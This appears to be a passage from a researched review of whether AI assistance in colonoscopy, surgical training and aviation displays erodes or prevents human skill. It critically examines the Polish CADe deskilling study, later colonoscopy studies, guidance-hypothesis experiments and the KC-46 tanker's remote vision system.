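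Several causes other than AI use are possible. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested workload. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors might see less. But Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the rise to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. If these patients replaced screening patients, the doctors may have been no busier.

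A long patient list does not necessarily make unaided doctors worse either. In *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a group in Montreal sorted 1,700 colonoscopies by their place in the doctor's day. Without CADe, the ADR was 39.4% for the first three patients and 40.9% for later ones. With CADe, it fell from 49.9% to 39.9%. The group attributed the drop to fatigue from repeated alerts. These results concern tiredness within a single day, and several months of fuller lists might have a different effect.

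The mix of patients also changed, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients before and 40% after. People who had been on a waiting list may have had milder complaints and fewer adenomas than those the centres saw promptly. The later group had more men (45.4% against 38.0%), which Budzyń and colleagues point out should have raised the ADR. But it was also slightly younger, and the adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains.

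She also finds the selection of patients unclear, and the number of examinations from each centre adds to that doubt. Budzyń and colleagues write that they included all eligible diagnostic colonoscopies, yet the four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations from before the AI arrived. Four centres would rarely produce such even numbers in three months, and afterwards they contributed between 110 and 192 examinations done without AI. One explanation is that each centre supplied about 200 records for the earlier period. In that case, the apparent doubling of work comes partly from how the researchers collected the data, and it matters how the centres chose those records.

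The researchers also worked from existing records and had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the colonoscope out. Doctors who hurry this inspection find fewer adenomas. Without the withdrawal times, the researchers can't tell whether the doctors spent less time looking or noticed less in the same amount of time.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one, could explain why Centre 3's detection rate fell further than Centre 2's. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that rates fell most at the two centres where they started highest. Regression is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, because it requires the four centres' combined rate to have been unusually high that autumn, and the confidence interval already allows for that kind of chance variation.

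Budzyń and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that the period was short and that doctors with decades of practice would not normally change much within a few months. In a December 2025 reply to letters, they were more cautious, calling the work hypothesis-generating and asking for trials to establish whether the effect is real. In one of those letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov of Sheba Medical Center in Israel drew attention to sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous but were not included in the study's ADR. Budzyń and colleagues agreed that any loss in detection might be greater for these lesions because they are harder to see.

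In another letter, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors had shifted their effort to other parts of the examination. With software checking each frame, a doctor might concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. This would be sensible while the software is on. The Polish data show no compensating gain, since detection of advanced adenomas and cancers stayed about level, but the study measured little that could have shown one.

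### Three years at one Japanese centre

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for much longer, from January 2021 to December 2023. Their centre installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and split patients equally between rooms with and without it, so doctors worked both ways throughout. The researchers excluded 13,245 of the 18,962 patients, including those with known polyps or inflammatory bowel disease and those examined by novices. They then used propensity-score matching to pair patients who had CADe with patients who did not but whose recorded characteristics made them equally likely to have had it. This left 2,356 patients in each group.

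The researchers divided the doctors into high detectors (25% or more) and low detectors, based on their ADR from before the software arrived. With CADe, both groups improved. Without it, the high detectors also improved over the three years, and the low detectors showed no significant change. Okumura and colleagues concluded that unaided detection had not declined.

They tracked performance with cumulative-sum (CUSUM) analysis, which keeps a running total of how far a doctor is ahead of or behind a target. In its simplest form, the total after n examinations is

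S = (x₁ − p) + (x₂ − p) + … + (xₙ − p)

where p is the target rate and each x is 1 if the doctor found an adenoma in that examination and 0 if not. With a target of 25%, a success adds 0.75 and an examination without an adenoma subtracts 0.25. A doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients finishes 5 points up. If the next 100 patients yield only 20, the total drops back to zero.

The slope of such a chart shows whether a doctor's performance is changing, and the height keeps rising as long as the doctor beats the target. With a target of 25%, a doctor whose detection rate slips from 35% in the first hundred patients to 28% in the second gains 10 points and then another 3, so the line still climbs while performance gets worse. Okumura and colleagues report that the high detectors' curves steepened, which is better evidence of improvement than a rising line alone. An editorial on the study,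 *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), praises the method as independent of sample size. The curve can be drawn after any number of patients, but over 100 patients chance typically moves the total about 4 points either way, enough to hide a real fall of 3 percentage points.

The result is more reassuring because the researchers chose the high detectors for their good past results. Regression to the mean should have lowered these doctors' rates a little, but they did not visibly fall. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for reasons unrelated to AI, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used CADe, so a gain from ordinary experience could have hidden a loss from relying on the software. The curve also begins around the time the software arrived, which makes it better suited to showing a slow decline than a quick early drop. The Polish figures,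 if they show a real drop, suggest a quick one.

Some of the study's investigators had developed the CADe system. The editorial lists this and the single centre as possible sources of bias, but still calls the study the first robust evidence that long use does not deskill doctors. "Robust" seems too strong for a single-centre study without an unexposed group.

The same editorial misdescribes the Polish study. It says the ADR fell most among less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 had finished their training, the least experienced had been in practice for eight years, and years of experience were not significantly associated with the ADR. The ADR fell more at the centres where it had started higher. The editorial also implies that the centres had withdrawn the AI, but the doctors were still using it on other days.

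In a later exchange of letters about the Japanese doctors' findings, Henry and East (2026) noted in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the group without CADe had significantly more adenomas of 6 mm and above, more high-grade adenomas (those closest to cancer) and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. They proposed that CADe draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones.

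The researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) with the counts.

| Finding | With CADe | Without CADe | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas | 72 (3.0%) | 79 (4.6%) | 0.009 |
| Invasive cancers | 16 (0.7%) | 31 (1.8%) | 0.001 |

These percentages appear to be shares of all the lesions found, roughly 2,300 to 2,400 with CADe and 1,700 without. They do not fit the 2,356 patients in each group, since 79 would then be 3.4%. CADe finds many extra small growths, so the same number of serious ones makes up a smaller share. With equal numbers of patients, 72 and 79 high-grade adenomas are nearly the same. The groups still differ in cancers, but a simple test on the two counts gives p ≈ 0.04, which is much weaker evidence of a difference than the published p-value suggests.

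The reply also notes that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across. A doctor is unlikely to overlook a growth of that size because of a distracting box, so the patients examined without CADe probably had more cancers to begin with. If so, the matching left the two groups unequal, which weakens any comparison between the rooms. It weakens the deskilling finding less, because that finding is based on the trend in unaided examinations.

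### Norwegian doctors before, during and after

The main later test is a study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had CADe, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before they began, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

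The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than using the ADR. The Norwegian quality register uses the same polyp measure because it needs no laboratory result.

| Doctors | Before CADe | With CADe | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |
| Less experienced (7) | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |

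The less experienced doctors found more with the software on. They seemed to keep some of the gain afterwards, but it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). The group's overall figure had been raised because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' rate fell by 1.1 points from the first phase to the last (interval about −4.9 to 2.7), though it rose for three of the six. A fall as large as the 6 points in the Polish study is therefore unlikely in this group, but one of 3 or 4 points is quite possible.

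Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of when detection was measured. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Any loss might therefore be temporary. For the experienced doctors, the average examination in the last phase came about four months after the average examination with CADe, long enough for a short-lived effect to fade.

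The choice of measure could also explain the difference. The doctors in Poland found fewer adenomas overall but as many advanced ones, so they were probably missing small growths. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, so a doctor who had stopped noticing 3 mm polyps would score as well as before.

The experienced Norwegians may also have relied little on the software. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and they had to turn it on themselves, whereas in Poland the software came on automatically on AI days. Removing an aid has little effect on people who paid little attention to it. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian colonoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise*. Most of those late in their careers said they had stopped using CADe because its alerts distracted them. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert, though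 none of the 13 relied on the software alone to find polyps. A study may therefore count doctors as exposed to AI when they have mostly ignored it.

Every Norwegian doctor went through the phases in the same order, so improvement over time could hide a loss here too. This matters more for the less experienced doctors, who were still learning and whose study period was about twice as long.

### A very large study that did not record when the AI was on

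The US Veterans Health Administration ran the largest study of CADe in routine use. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 randomly chosen facilities that received the devices and 97 that did not. After the devices arrived, the ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities that had them and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

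The study did not measure unaided performance. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the researchers had no record of whether the doctor used CADe in a given colonoscopy. Of the 124 doctors who answered a survey, roughly three in four said that they used it for over 80% of the patients they examined for screening or surveillance. The 54.9% figure therefore combines colonoscopies done with and without CADe.

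Suppose doctors used the software for exactly 80% of patients. If they still found adenomas in 50.7% of the other patients, as before, they must have found them in about 56% of patients when using it. If their unaided rate had dropped to 45%, a rate of 57.4% with the software would give the same overall detection rate. Dominitz and colleagues therefore describe the question of deskilling as undetermined.

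At the Veterans facilities, the ADR rose above the doctors' own earlier level once AI was available, while the Polish doctors stayed below theirs even on AI days. The comparison facilities had no CADe, so a drop in unaided skill among AI users can't have produced the benefit. This is evidence against the suggestion that deskilled control groups fully explain the gains in randomised trials. The rise at the Veterans facilities also makes it a little more likely that something other than AI lowered the Polish rates, although American and Polish doctors started from very different levels and used different software.

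The doctors' own impressions would not have reliably shown whether they detected less without AI. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that 40% of those surveyed thought the software had no effect on their adenoma detection rate, although the rate had risen in every group from the weakest detectors to the strongest. Doctors who don't notice a gain of 4 points may well not notice a loss of the same size. It is also becoming harder to compare them with colonoscopists who have never used AI. The Veterans Health Administration, for example, used these results to decide to buy the devices for all its facilities.

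### Less effort or less skill

Even if AI did cause the fall in detection in Poland, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that people who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it, which describes a loss of effort. Deskilling in the strict sense comes from reduced practice, and these doctors had not practised much less. On average, each did about 42 unaided diagnostic colonoscopies in the earlier period and 34 in the later one, plus 39 with AI. Osmani doubted that a clinician with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might only have changed their habits.

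An experiment could separate the two by randomly assigning doctors as well as days, so that some doctors never had AI while others alternated as in Poland. On the days without AI, researchers would record withdrawal times and have a second doctor re-examine some patients immediately. Counting the adenomas the first doctor missed would give a result that depends much less on how many the patients had.

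Each doctor would also watch recorded clips without AI, after being told to find every polyp and that their score would count. The pattern of results should then differ.

| Measurement without AI | If doctors are trying less | If doctors have lost skill |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal time | Shorter than among doctors who never had AI | About the same |
| Adenomas missed in patients | More | More |
| Polyps found in clips when trying hard | As many as doctors who never had AI | Fewer |
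| After AI has gone for good | Quick recovery | Slow recovery, with practice |

The distinction would not always be clear. A doctor who has lost the habit of scanning the whole picture may need some weeks to regain it, however hard they try. Video clips also test only whether someone recognises a polyp on the screen, while much of colonoscopy is steering the instrument so that the polyp comes into view.

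Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials, in which each participant works both with and without AI, in random order. Syfrah (2026), a site that republishes trial registrations, lists one at a hospital in Larissa, Greece, but it has ten participants, all trainees, and its main results are not due until March 2027. The Polish centres could provide an answer sooner. Their screening programme was due to resume after December 2022, which should have restored roughly the earlier mix of patients. If the centres kept alternating AI and non-AI days, their 2023 records would show whether the unaided ADR returned to 28% while the doctors were still using AI.

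## Learning a perceptual skill with the aid switched on

The Polish colonoscopists had each examined more than 2,000 patients before software began drawing boxes for them. A trainee who starts today may rarely search a bowel without those boxes. This trainee has no skill to lose yet but may never acquire it, a problem called upskilling inhibition. Psychologists who study how people learn movements have a theory that predicts this problem and have developed the kind of test that can detect it.

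### Feedback that helps only while it lasts

In a 1984 review, the motor-learning researchers Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed what is now called the guidance hypothesis. It holds that feedback after every attempt steers learners towards the right response, so they do well during practice. But they also come to depend on the feedback, and in a later test without it they do worse than people who received less feedback during practice.

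*Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) suggests that learners who are told their score after every attempt may never learn to detect their own errors. Its main example, written for the US Army, is rifle training. Soldiers who always find out where the shot went may do well on the range but badly in dust or smoke, when they can't tell whether they hit the target.

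Good scores during practice are weak evidence of learning. Researchers get better evidence from a retention test, in which everyone repeats the task after a break under the same conditions, often without feedback. A transfer test changes the task or the conditions. For people who trained with an aid, working with it switched off is both a retention test and a transfer test.

Some early experiments supported the hypothesis. People who received feedback on 10% of their attempts at a simple positioning task were less accurate during practice than people who received it every time, but more accurate on a later day without feedback. However, everyone received feedback ten times, so the 10% group made 100 attempts and the other group made ten. The extra practice could explain why the 10% group was more accurate later.

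Schmidt and Shapiro removed this flaw. Their students moved a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, and tried to finish in exactly 550 milliseconds. Sixteen students heard their time after each of 102 attempts, and another 16 heard it after every third attempt. The group with less feedback made larger errors during practice. Two days later, when nobody received feedback, that group tended to be more accurate, but the difference was far from significant. Schmidt and Shapiro nevertheless concluded from their full series of experiments that less feedback improves retention.

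Later reviews are less favourable to the guidance hypothesis. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found no significant effect of reducing feedback, either during practice or afterwards. They also judged the studies severely underpowered, meaning too small to detect a realistic effect reliably. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* found that less feedback gave an advantage of 0.06 standard deviations on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones. The hypothesis predicts a larger advantage on delayed tests, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). The hypothesis is a reasonable prediction to test, but the evidence does not justify presenting it as a basic principle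 of learning, as some textbooks do.

### How an overlay differs from feedback

An overlay that is always on resembles feedback on every attempt, because trainees never have to wonder whether they have found the ureter. But the students with the slide had to make the movement before they heard their time, whereas an overlay shows the answer before the trainee guesses, so the trainee can skip the search. If the guidance hypothesis is right, an overlay should therefore create more dependence than feedback does.

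An overlay may also help trainees learn to recognise anatomy. Someone who doesn't know what a ureter looks like needs to see many examples with the ureter pointed out, and an overlay provides them in a variety of patients. Anatomy teachers use labelled pictures for the same reason. How much trainees learn may depend on whether they study the tissue under the colour or only use the colour to avoid the ureter.

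Scores with the overlay on can't show which of these is happening, because both kinds of trainee will do well. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues, 2026) warns that a trainee given continuous prompts may complete an operation without forming a lasting mental model of the anatomy. It treats performance after the guidance is removed as the critical test.

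### Drilling the bone behind the ear

Psychologists and surgeons in Berlin and Leipzig published one of the first such tests in 2011, using a navigation system without AI. They chose mastoidectomy, which removes infected bone behind the ear. The surgeon has to drill close to the facial nerve, a large vein called the sigmoid sinus and the membrane around the brain. A member of the team outlined these structures on a CT scan beforehand. The system tracked the drill and stopped it at the edge of the safe area.

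In their first experiment, 14 medical students and newly qualified doctors operated on artificial skulls, once with the system and once without. They injured the sigmoid sinus in three of the 14 operations without the system and in none with it. But operations took 100 minutes on average with the system and 64 without it, largely because the drill also stopped for technical reasons, such as when the camera lost sight of it. Partway through, the researchers asked three questions about the anatomy of that skull. Participants answered 1.0 correctly on average with the system and 1.64 without it, which raised the possibility that people who train with the system learn less anatomy.

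The researchers then randomly assigned 21 medical students to do five practice operations either with the system (11 students) or without it (ten). Before and after this training, all of them operated without the system. Both groups improved, and on most measures by similar amounts. Average scores on the anatomy questions rose from 1.1 to 2.0, with no significant difference between the groups. Both groups also got better at remembering which steps they had completed and estimating how much time they still needed. Nobody injured a protected structure in the final operation.

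The researchers concluded that the system had not prevented the students from learning. The absence of injuries only weakly supports this, because 11 operations without an injury are compatible with a true injury rate of up to about 24%. They also argued that all differences between the groups were very small, but this does not fit an expert's ratings of the finished drilling. Students who practised without the system received significantly better ratings, averaged over the operations before and after training. The groups' ratings also changed by different amounts, although this difference was not significant (p < 0.10). With 21 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on learning.

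If the result is right, the system's design may explain it. The system intervened only when the drill reached the edge of the safe area, so the students had to guide the drill themselves until then. They looked at the bone through a microscope and saw the navigation picture on a separate screen. The researchers compared the system to training wheels and warned that trainees might rely on it more in keyhole surgery, where they can't see the operating site directly.

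An aid that shows trainees where to drill gives much more guidance. *The Effect of Simulator-Integrated Tutoring for Guidance in Virtual Reality Simulation Training* (Andersen, Mikkelsen and Sørensen, 2020) tested such an aid on a mastoidectomy simulator, again without AI. Green lighting marked the bone to remove. Sixteen medical students trained with the lighting on for some operations and off for others, and 14 trained without it.

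Two raters who did not know which students had received help scored the finished drilling 3.8 points higher when it was done with the lighting on. In later operations without the lighting, the tutored students scored no higher than the others, although they drilled more efficiently according to the simulator's measurements. Andersen and colleagues suspect that the students stopped thinking about the task while the lighting was on.

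A trainer who judged these students only on operations with the lighting on would have overestimated their skill. But the experiment found a lack of lasting benefit in the finished drilling, not harm. It also compared two separately recruited cohorts without random assignment, so the students may have differed from the start.

Neither of these studies shows how much skill remains months after training. The German students took the final test in the session after their last practice operation. *Retention of mastoidectomy skills after virtual reality simulation* describes a study that tested 36 students after three months, but that study compared ways of spacing out practice, not training with and without an aid.

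### A small laparoscopic pilot with simulated AI

Nelson, Kas and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of help in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistants on the Acquisition of Laparoscopic Surgical...*. They gave 24 people aged 18 to 25 a computer task that imitates steering a laparoscope. Participants used a mouse and keyboard to move a virtual camera until they could see a circle inside a box. The camera pointed 45 degrees away from the line of the instrument, so pushing it forward moved the view sideways as well as closer.

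Eight participants had no help. Another eight had a second picture, which showed the instrument and the room from outside. The last eight had a guide that showed where to move the mouse and which key to press once the box was in view. The researchers built both aids to imitate possible future AI systems and added errors to them. Everyone trained in four weekly sessions, then in a fifth session did 45 trials without help.

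Nelson and colleagues report no significant reliance on the assistance. Participants who had trained with the step-by-step guide did slightly worse on some measures in the final session than in the last training session, but not significantly. However, they did worse than both other groups on every measure in the final session. On one measure of how far the camera travelled, where lower is better, they averaged 2.59, compared with 1.95 for participants who had trained without help and 1.78 for those who had trained with the outside view.

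A group of eight is too small to tell whether the guide made people worse. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 1.5 for the difference between the guided and unaided groups, so training with the guide could have made the camera's path anything from a tenth shorter to three-quarters longer. An experiment of this size has roughly a one in seven chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider medium-sized. For an 80% chance, it would need about 64 people in each group.

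Nelson and colleagues call the work a pilot, acknowledge its low statistical power and plan a larger version. People could complete the task by following the step-by-step guide without looking at the main picture, so the guide may have kept them from learning how the camera moved. Those with the outside view still had to work out the movements themselves. But the errors added to the guide may also have been more disruptive, and the researchers suggest the task was too easy for people to need much help. The study doesn't show that training with AI is safe, and the average results for the guide were in the direction the guidance hypothesis predicts.

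### Does AI teach people to see?

Trainees find more adenomas while AI is helping them. *Effect of Real-Time Computer-Aided Polyp Detection System (ENDO-AID) on Adenoma Detection* (Lau, Ho and colleagues, 2024) reports the ENDOAID-TRAIN trial from Hong Kong, which randomly assigned patients to colonoscopy with or without computer-aided detection. Trainees who had done fewer than 500 procedures performed the colonoscopies. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, the adenoma detection rate was 13 percentage points higher with the software. The relative increase was 58% among beginners and 36% among intermediate trainees.

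The trial measured unaided performance only in the patients assigned to ordinary colonoscopy. Because it randomised patients, it did not compare trainees who learned with the software against trainees who learned without it. The 13-point gain therefore shows how much the software helped trainees during an examination, and is little evidence of what they learned. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 meta-analysis of trials that compared aided with ordinary colonoscopy, has the same limitation. So do the breast-imaging experiments with radiology residents, which recorded the residents' answers while they could see an AI result.

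*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what doctors learn when they train with AI. It is a retrospective study of six doctors in Poland, three of whom trained with computer-aided detection (CADe) and three without. Completing the training required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers counted what each doctor found in the next 1,000 examinations without AI.

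| Unaided examinations after training | Doctors trained with CADe | Doctors trained without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| At least one sessile lesion (a growth without a stalk) found | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| At least one advanced adenoma found | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Median time spent withdrawing the colonoscope | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

This is the opposite of what upskilling inhibition predicts. The longer withdrawal time may explain part of the difference. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training gave the doctors a habit of inspecting the bowel thoroughly. If so, training with the software made them more patient as well as, or instead of, better at recognition. But withdrawal times were missing for 38% of the examinations.

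The published confidence interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, makes the result look more certain than it is. It is based on 6,000 patients, but the comparison is between three AI-trained doctors and three others. Six people can be split into two such groups in 20 ways, so even if all three AI-trained doctors had a higher ADR than all three of the others, a random split would produce that result one time in 20. The assignment was also not random, and trainees' ADR ranged from 14% to 36% in earlier work cited in the paper. With that much variation, three doctors who were good at detecting adenomas could easily have ended up in the same group.

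The less experienced doctors in Norway provide some further evidence. Pedersen and colleagues had expected their improvement with CADe to last after its removal, but it did not clearly last. The share of their patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom these doctors found polyps less often, also fell from 26% before the software to 15% after its removal, which should have raised the detection rate. Of the four doctors who did most of the examinations in the last phase, two found polyps more often than before they had the software, one found them equally often, and one had a detection rate that fell from 46% to 37%. None of the seven doctors was a complete beginner, so their results do not show what happens to people who learn with the software from the start.

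AI can also teach by assessing a trainee's performance and suggesting improvements, without marking the answer on the image. Giglio, Fazlollahi and colleagues (2025) tested such a tutor in a randomised trial with medical students on a brain-surgery simulator. They compared the AI tutor alone with personal instruction from an expert who also used AI, and measured skill transfer among other outcomes. McGill University, where the researchers work, reports that AI tutoring worked better when paired with human instruction. The trial compared ways of using an AI tutor, so it doesn't show what happens to trainees who always see an overlay.

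### Never having learned and being out of practice

A trainee who has always used an overlay and an expert who has relied on one for years might do equally badly when it is switched off. We expect the expert to recover faster, because relearning a skill usually takes less practice than learning it. Experts may also be more likely to notice the problem, because they remember how they used to find the ureter, while a trainee may not know there are other cues to look for. The ratings that surgeons gave to overlays on videos of oesophageal operations provide indirect support, since the novices' ratings followed the overlays' measured accuracy less closely than the experts' did.

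To test directly whether recovery differs, a study would need both people who have lost the skill and people who never acquired it. Pedersen and colleagues tested experienced and less experienced doctors after removing the software, but neither group had clearly lost skill. The Polish colonoscopists may have lost some, but they were still using AI on other days when the study measured their performance, and it did not follow them after they had stopped. The students in the mastoidectomy and laparoscopy experiments were beginners, so their results concern only how people acquire a skill. Velicki and colleagues write that nobody has yet established that AI erodes manual skill in cardiac surgery.

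Researchers could test the difference by finding experienced surgeons and trainees who score equally badly without the aid. Both groups would then practise without it, receive the same feedback after each case and take a new test every ten cases. If the experienced surgeons reached the normal unaided standard after 20 cases and the trainees after 80, the trainees would have needed 60 more cases of training despite starting with the same scores.

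## Pilots, tanker crews and machine operators who judge depth from displays

Aircrew and machine operators also judge distance through displays, and a mistake can damage an aircraft or a machine. Most research on their work involves no AI, but it can still show how a poor picture misleads skilled people and how guidance on a display draws their attention.

| Work | What the person relies on | AI in the image? | What researchers measured |
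|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling from a KC-46 tanker | Stereo cameras and a 3D display | None in the official descriptions | Contacts in the wrong place |
| Flying with night-vision goggles | Amplified light | No | Crews' reports of illusions |
| Operating cranes, excavators or underwater vehicles remotely | Cameras | Sometimes | Mostly speed, accuracy and image quality |
| Flying with synthetic vision | Terrain drawn from a database | No | Whether pilots noticed unexpected events |
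| Flying an airliner with automation | Autopilot and computed navigation | No | Flying with the automation off |

### Refuelling an aircraft from camera images

The KC-46 is a US Air Force tanker that Boeing builds from its 767 airliner. To take on fuel, the pilot of the receiving aircraft flies close to the end of the boom, a rigid telescoping tube under the tanker's tail. An operator on the tanker then extends the boom and guides its nozzle into a receptacle on the other aircraft.

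On older tankers, the operator lies or sits at a window and watches the boom directly. The US Government Accountability Office's report *KC-46 Tanker* (2022) describes how the KC-46 replaced the window with the Remote Vision System (RVS). The operator sits near the cockpit and looks at a 3D display. One pair of cameras supplies a visible-light picture, and a second pair supplies an infrared picture for refuelling in the dark.

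In tests of the KC-46 tanker, operators often struck the receiving aircraft outside the receptacle and complained of eye strain and headaches, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's summary *KC-46 Remote Vision System (RVS)*. The summary describes refuelling as worse than on the older tankers but gives no strike rate for either type. In some cases the operator did not know that the nozzle had hit anything. These undetected contacts damaged the coating of some receiving aircraft, and such damage can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar, according to GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026).

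Some of the system's faults were obvious to operators. At certain sun angles, glare briefly washed out or blacked out the picture. At night, operators could not tell the tip of the boom from the receiving aircraft in the infrared image. The poor depth perception was harder to notice, because the display could look normal when the tip of the boom was not where it seemed to be.

Operators also lacked information that might have helped them correct misjudgments made from the display. The Pentagon operational testing office's *KC-46A* entry for fiscal year 2019 lists four main deficiencies, including that the operator's station did not indicate high sideways loads on the boom. A laparoscopic surgeon who misjudges a distance can at least feel some resistance through the instrument.

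Boeing and the government's experts described the cause somewhat differently. According to DOT&E's *KC-46A* entry for the previous year, Boeing traced the contacts to reduced visual acuity (operators could not see enough fine detail) and changed the software. The testers found that the change fixed a few display faults but was not an adequate solution overall. They recommended hardware changes to improve depth perception as well as acuity. AFRL blames washed-out images and 3D distortion.

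### How a stereo picture can mislead

Winterbottom, Gaska and colleagues, who studied vision for the Air Force, describe stereo vision as relatively immune to misinterpretation. That makes sense for someone looking at a real scene, because the distance between their eyes stays the same. When someone views camera images on a stereo screen, the depth they see also depends on how far apart the cameras are, how large the picture is and where they sit.

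For two points at slightly different distances, the difference between the left and right views is roughly

disparity ≈ b × Δz / z²

Here b is the separation of the eyes or cameras, z is the distance to the points and Δz is how much farther away one point is than the other. The result is the disparity in radians. Suppose a nozzle is 30 cm short of a receptacle 15 metres away. For eyes 6.4 cm apart, the disparity is 0.064 × 0.3 / 15² = 0.000085 radians, or about 18 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Many people could barely see a difference that small. Cameras four times as far apart would raise the disparity to about 70 arcseconds.

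Wider spacing makes the gap easier to see, but it also changes how deep it looks. An operator who judges the depth as they would through a window may extend the boom too far or not far enough. These distances are only an example, and the official reports do not break down the KC-46's distortion in this way.

Experiments suggest that stereo cameras can help with this kind of task. Winterbottom, Lloyd and colleagues (2016), in *Stereoscopic Remote Vision System Aerial Refueling Visual Performance*, found that the cameras generally improved simulated refuelling. People who scored worse on vision tests performed worse and felt more discomfort, and newer computer-based tests predicted these problems better than standard eye tests did. In *Manual Control Behavior in Stereoscopic Vision-Enhanced Depth Control Tasks*, another experiment modelled on refuelling, people followed a moving target less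 accurately in depth than up and down the screen. Exaggerating the stereo effect beyond that of natural vision made them much better at following it in depth.

Some distortion of depth can be useful if it is consistent and people have learned to work with it. The trouble with judging depth on the KC-46 tanker probably came from several faults, including distortion, lack of detail and changing light. The replacement system changes both the cameras and the display, so better results will not show which fault mattered most.

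### Restrictions now and a new system in 2028

Misplaced contacts can have causes other than visual error. DOT&E reported in 2023 that a fault in the mechanism that extends the boom could also cause contacts outside the receptacle. In July 2025, a KC-46 lost its boom over the Atlantic while refuelling an F-22. Defence Blog's *Boeing KC-46 boom falls into Atlantic in second snap-off in a year* describes an investigation that pointed to the F-22 pilot's handling and the stiffness of the boom, so the accident is not evidence against the cameras.

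The Air Force has limited refuelling in lighting that the RVS handles badly. DOT&E's *KC-46A Pegasus* entry for fiscal year 2022 reports no undetected contacts outside the receptacle in that year's operational tests, and suggests that the restrictions were adequate. Software updates and growing experience could also have helped prevent such contacts. But crews had to interrupt refuelling when the light changed.

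The small number of tests also limits what can be concluded from the zero. By then the testers had completed just over 160 refuelling events since 2019, some with a hose instead of the boom. Even if all 160 had used the boom and taken place that year, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of about one undetected contact in 50 events.

The replacement, RVS 2.0, has higher-resolution colour cameras and a new 3D display. AFRL, which helped design it, quotes operators who tried a prototype display and said it was much closer to looking through a window. Their comments are encouraging but do not show that operators place the nozzle more accurately. In 2022, GAO urged the Air Force to test a prototype in operational conditions before or soon after approving the design, but the Air Force did not agree.

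RVS 2.0 first flew in November 2025. Boeing (2026) announced in June that it had completed the first phase of flight testing and that the tests had validated the cameras' optical performance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46’s New Remote Vision System Completes Initial ‘Non-Contact’ Testing* reports that no one had yet used the system to connect with another aircraft. These flights therefore could not show whether operators using it will still hit aircraft in the wrong place.

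In 2022, the Air Force and Boeing expected to finish developing the KC-46 tanker's new vision system by the middle of 2024. They now expect certification in the last three months of 2027 and the first installations in early 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46 Plan Vows Readiness Boost but Vision System Slips to 2028*. Refitting the existing tankers should take seven years, so some crews may still be using the original system in the 2030s.

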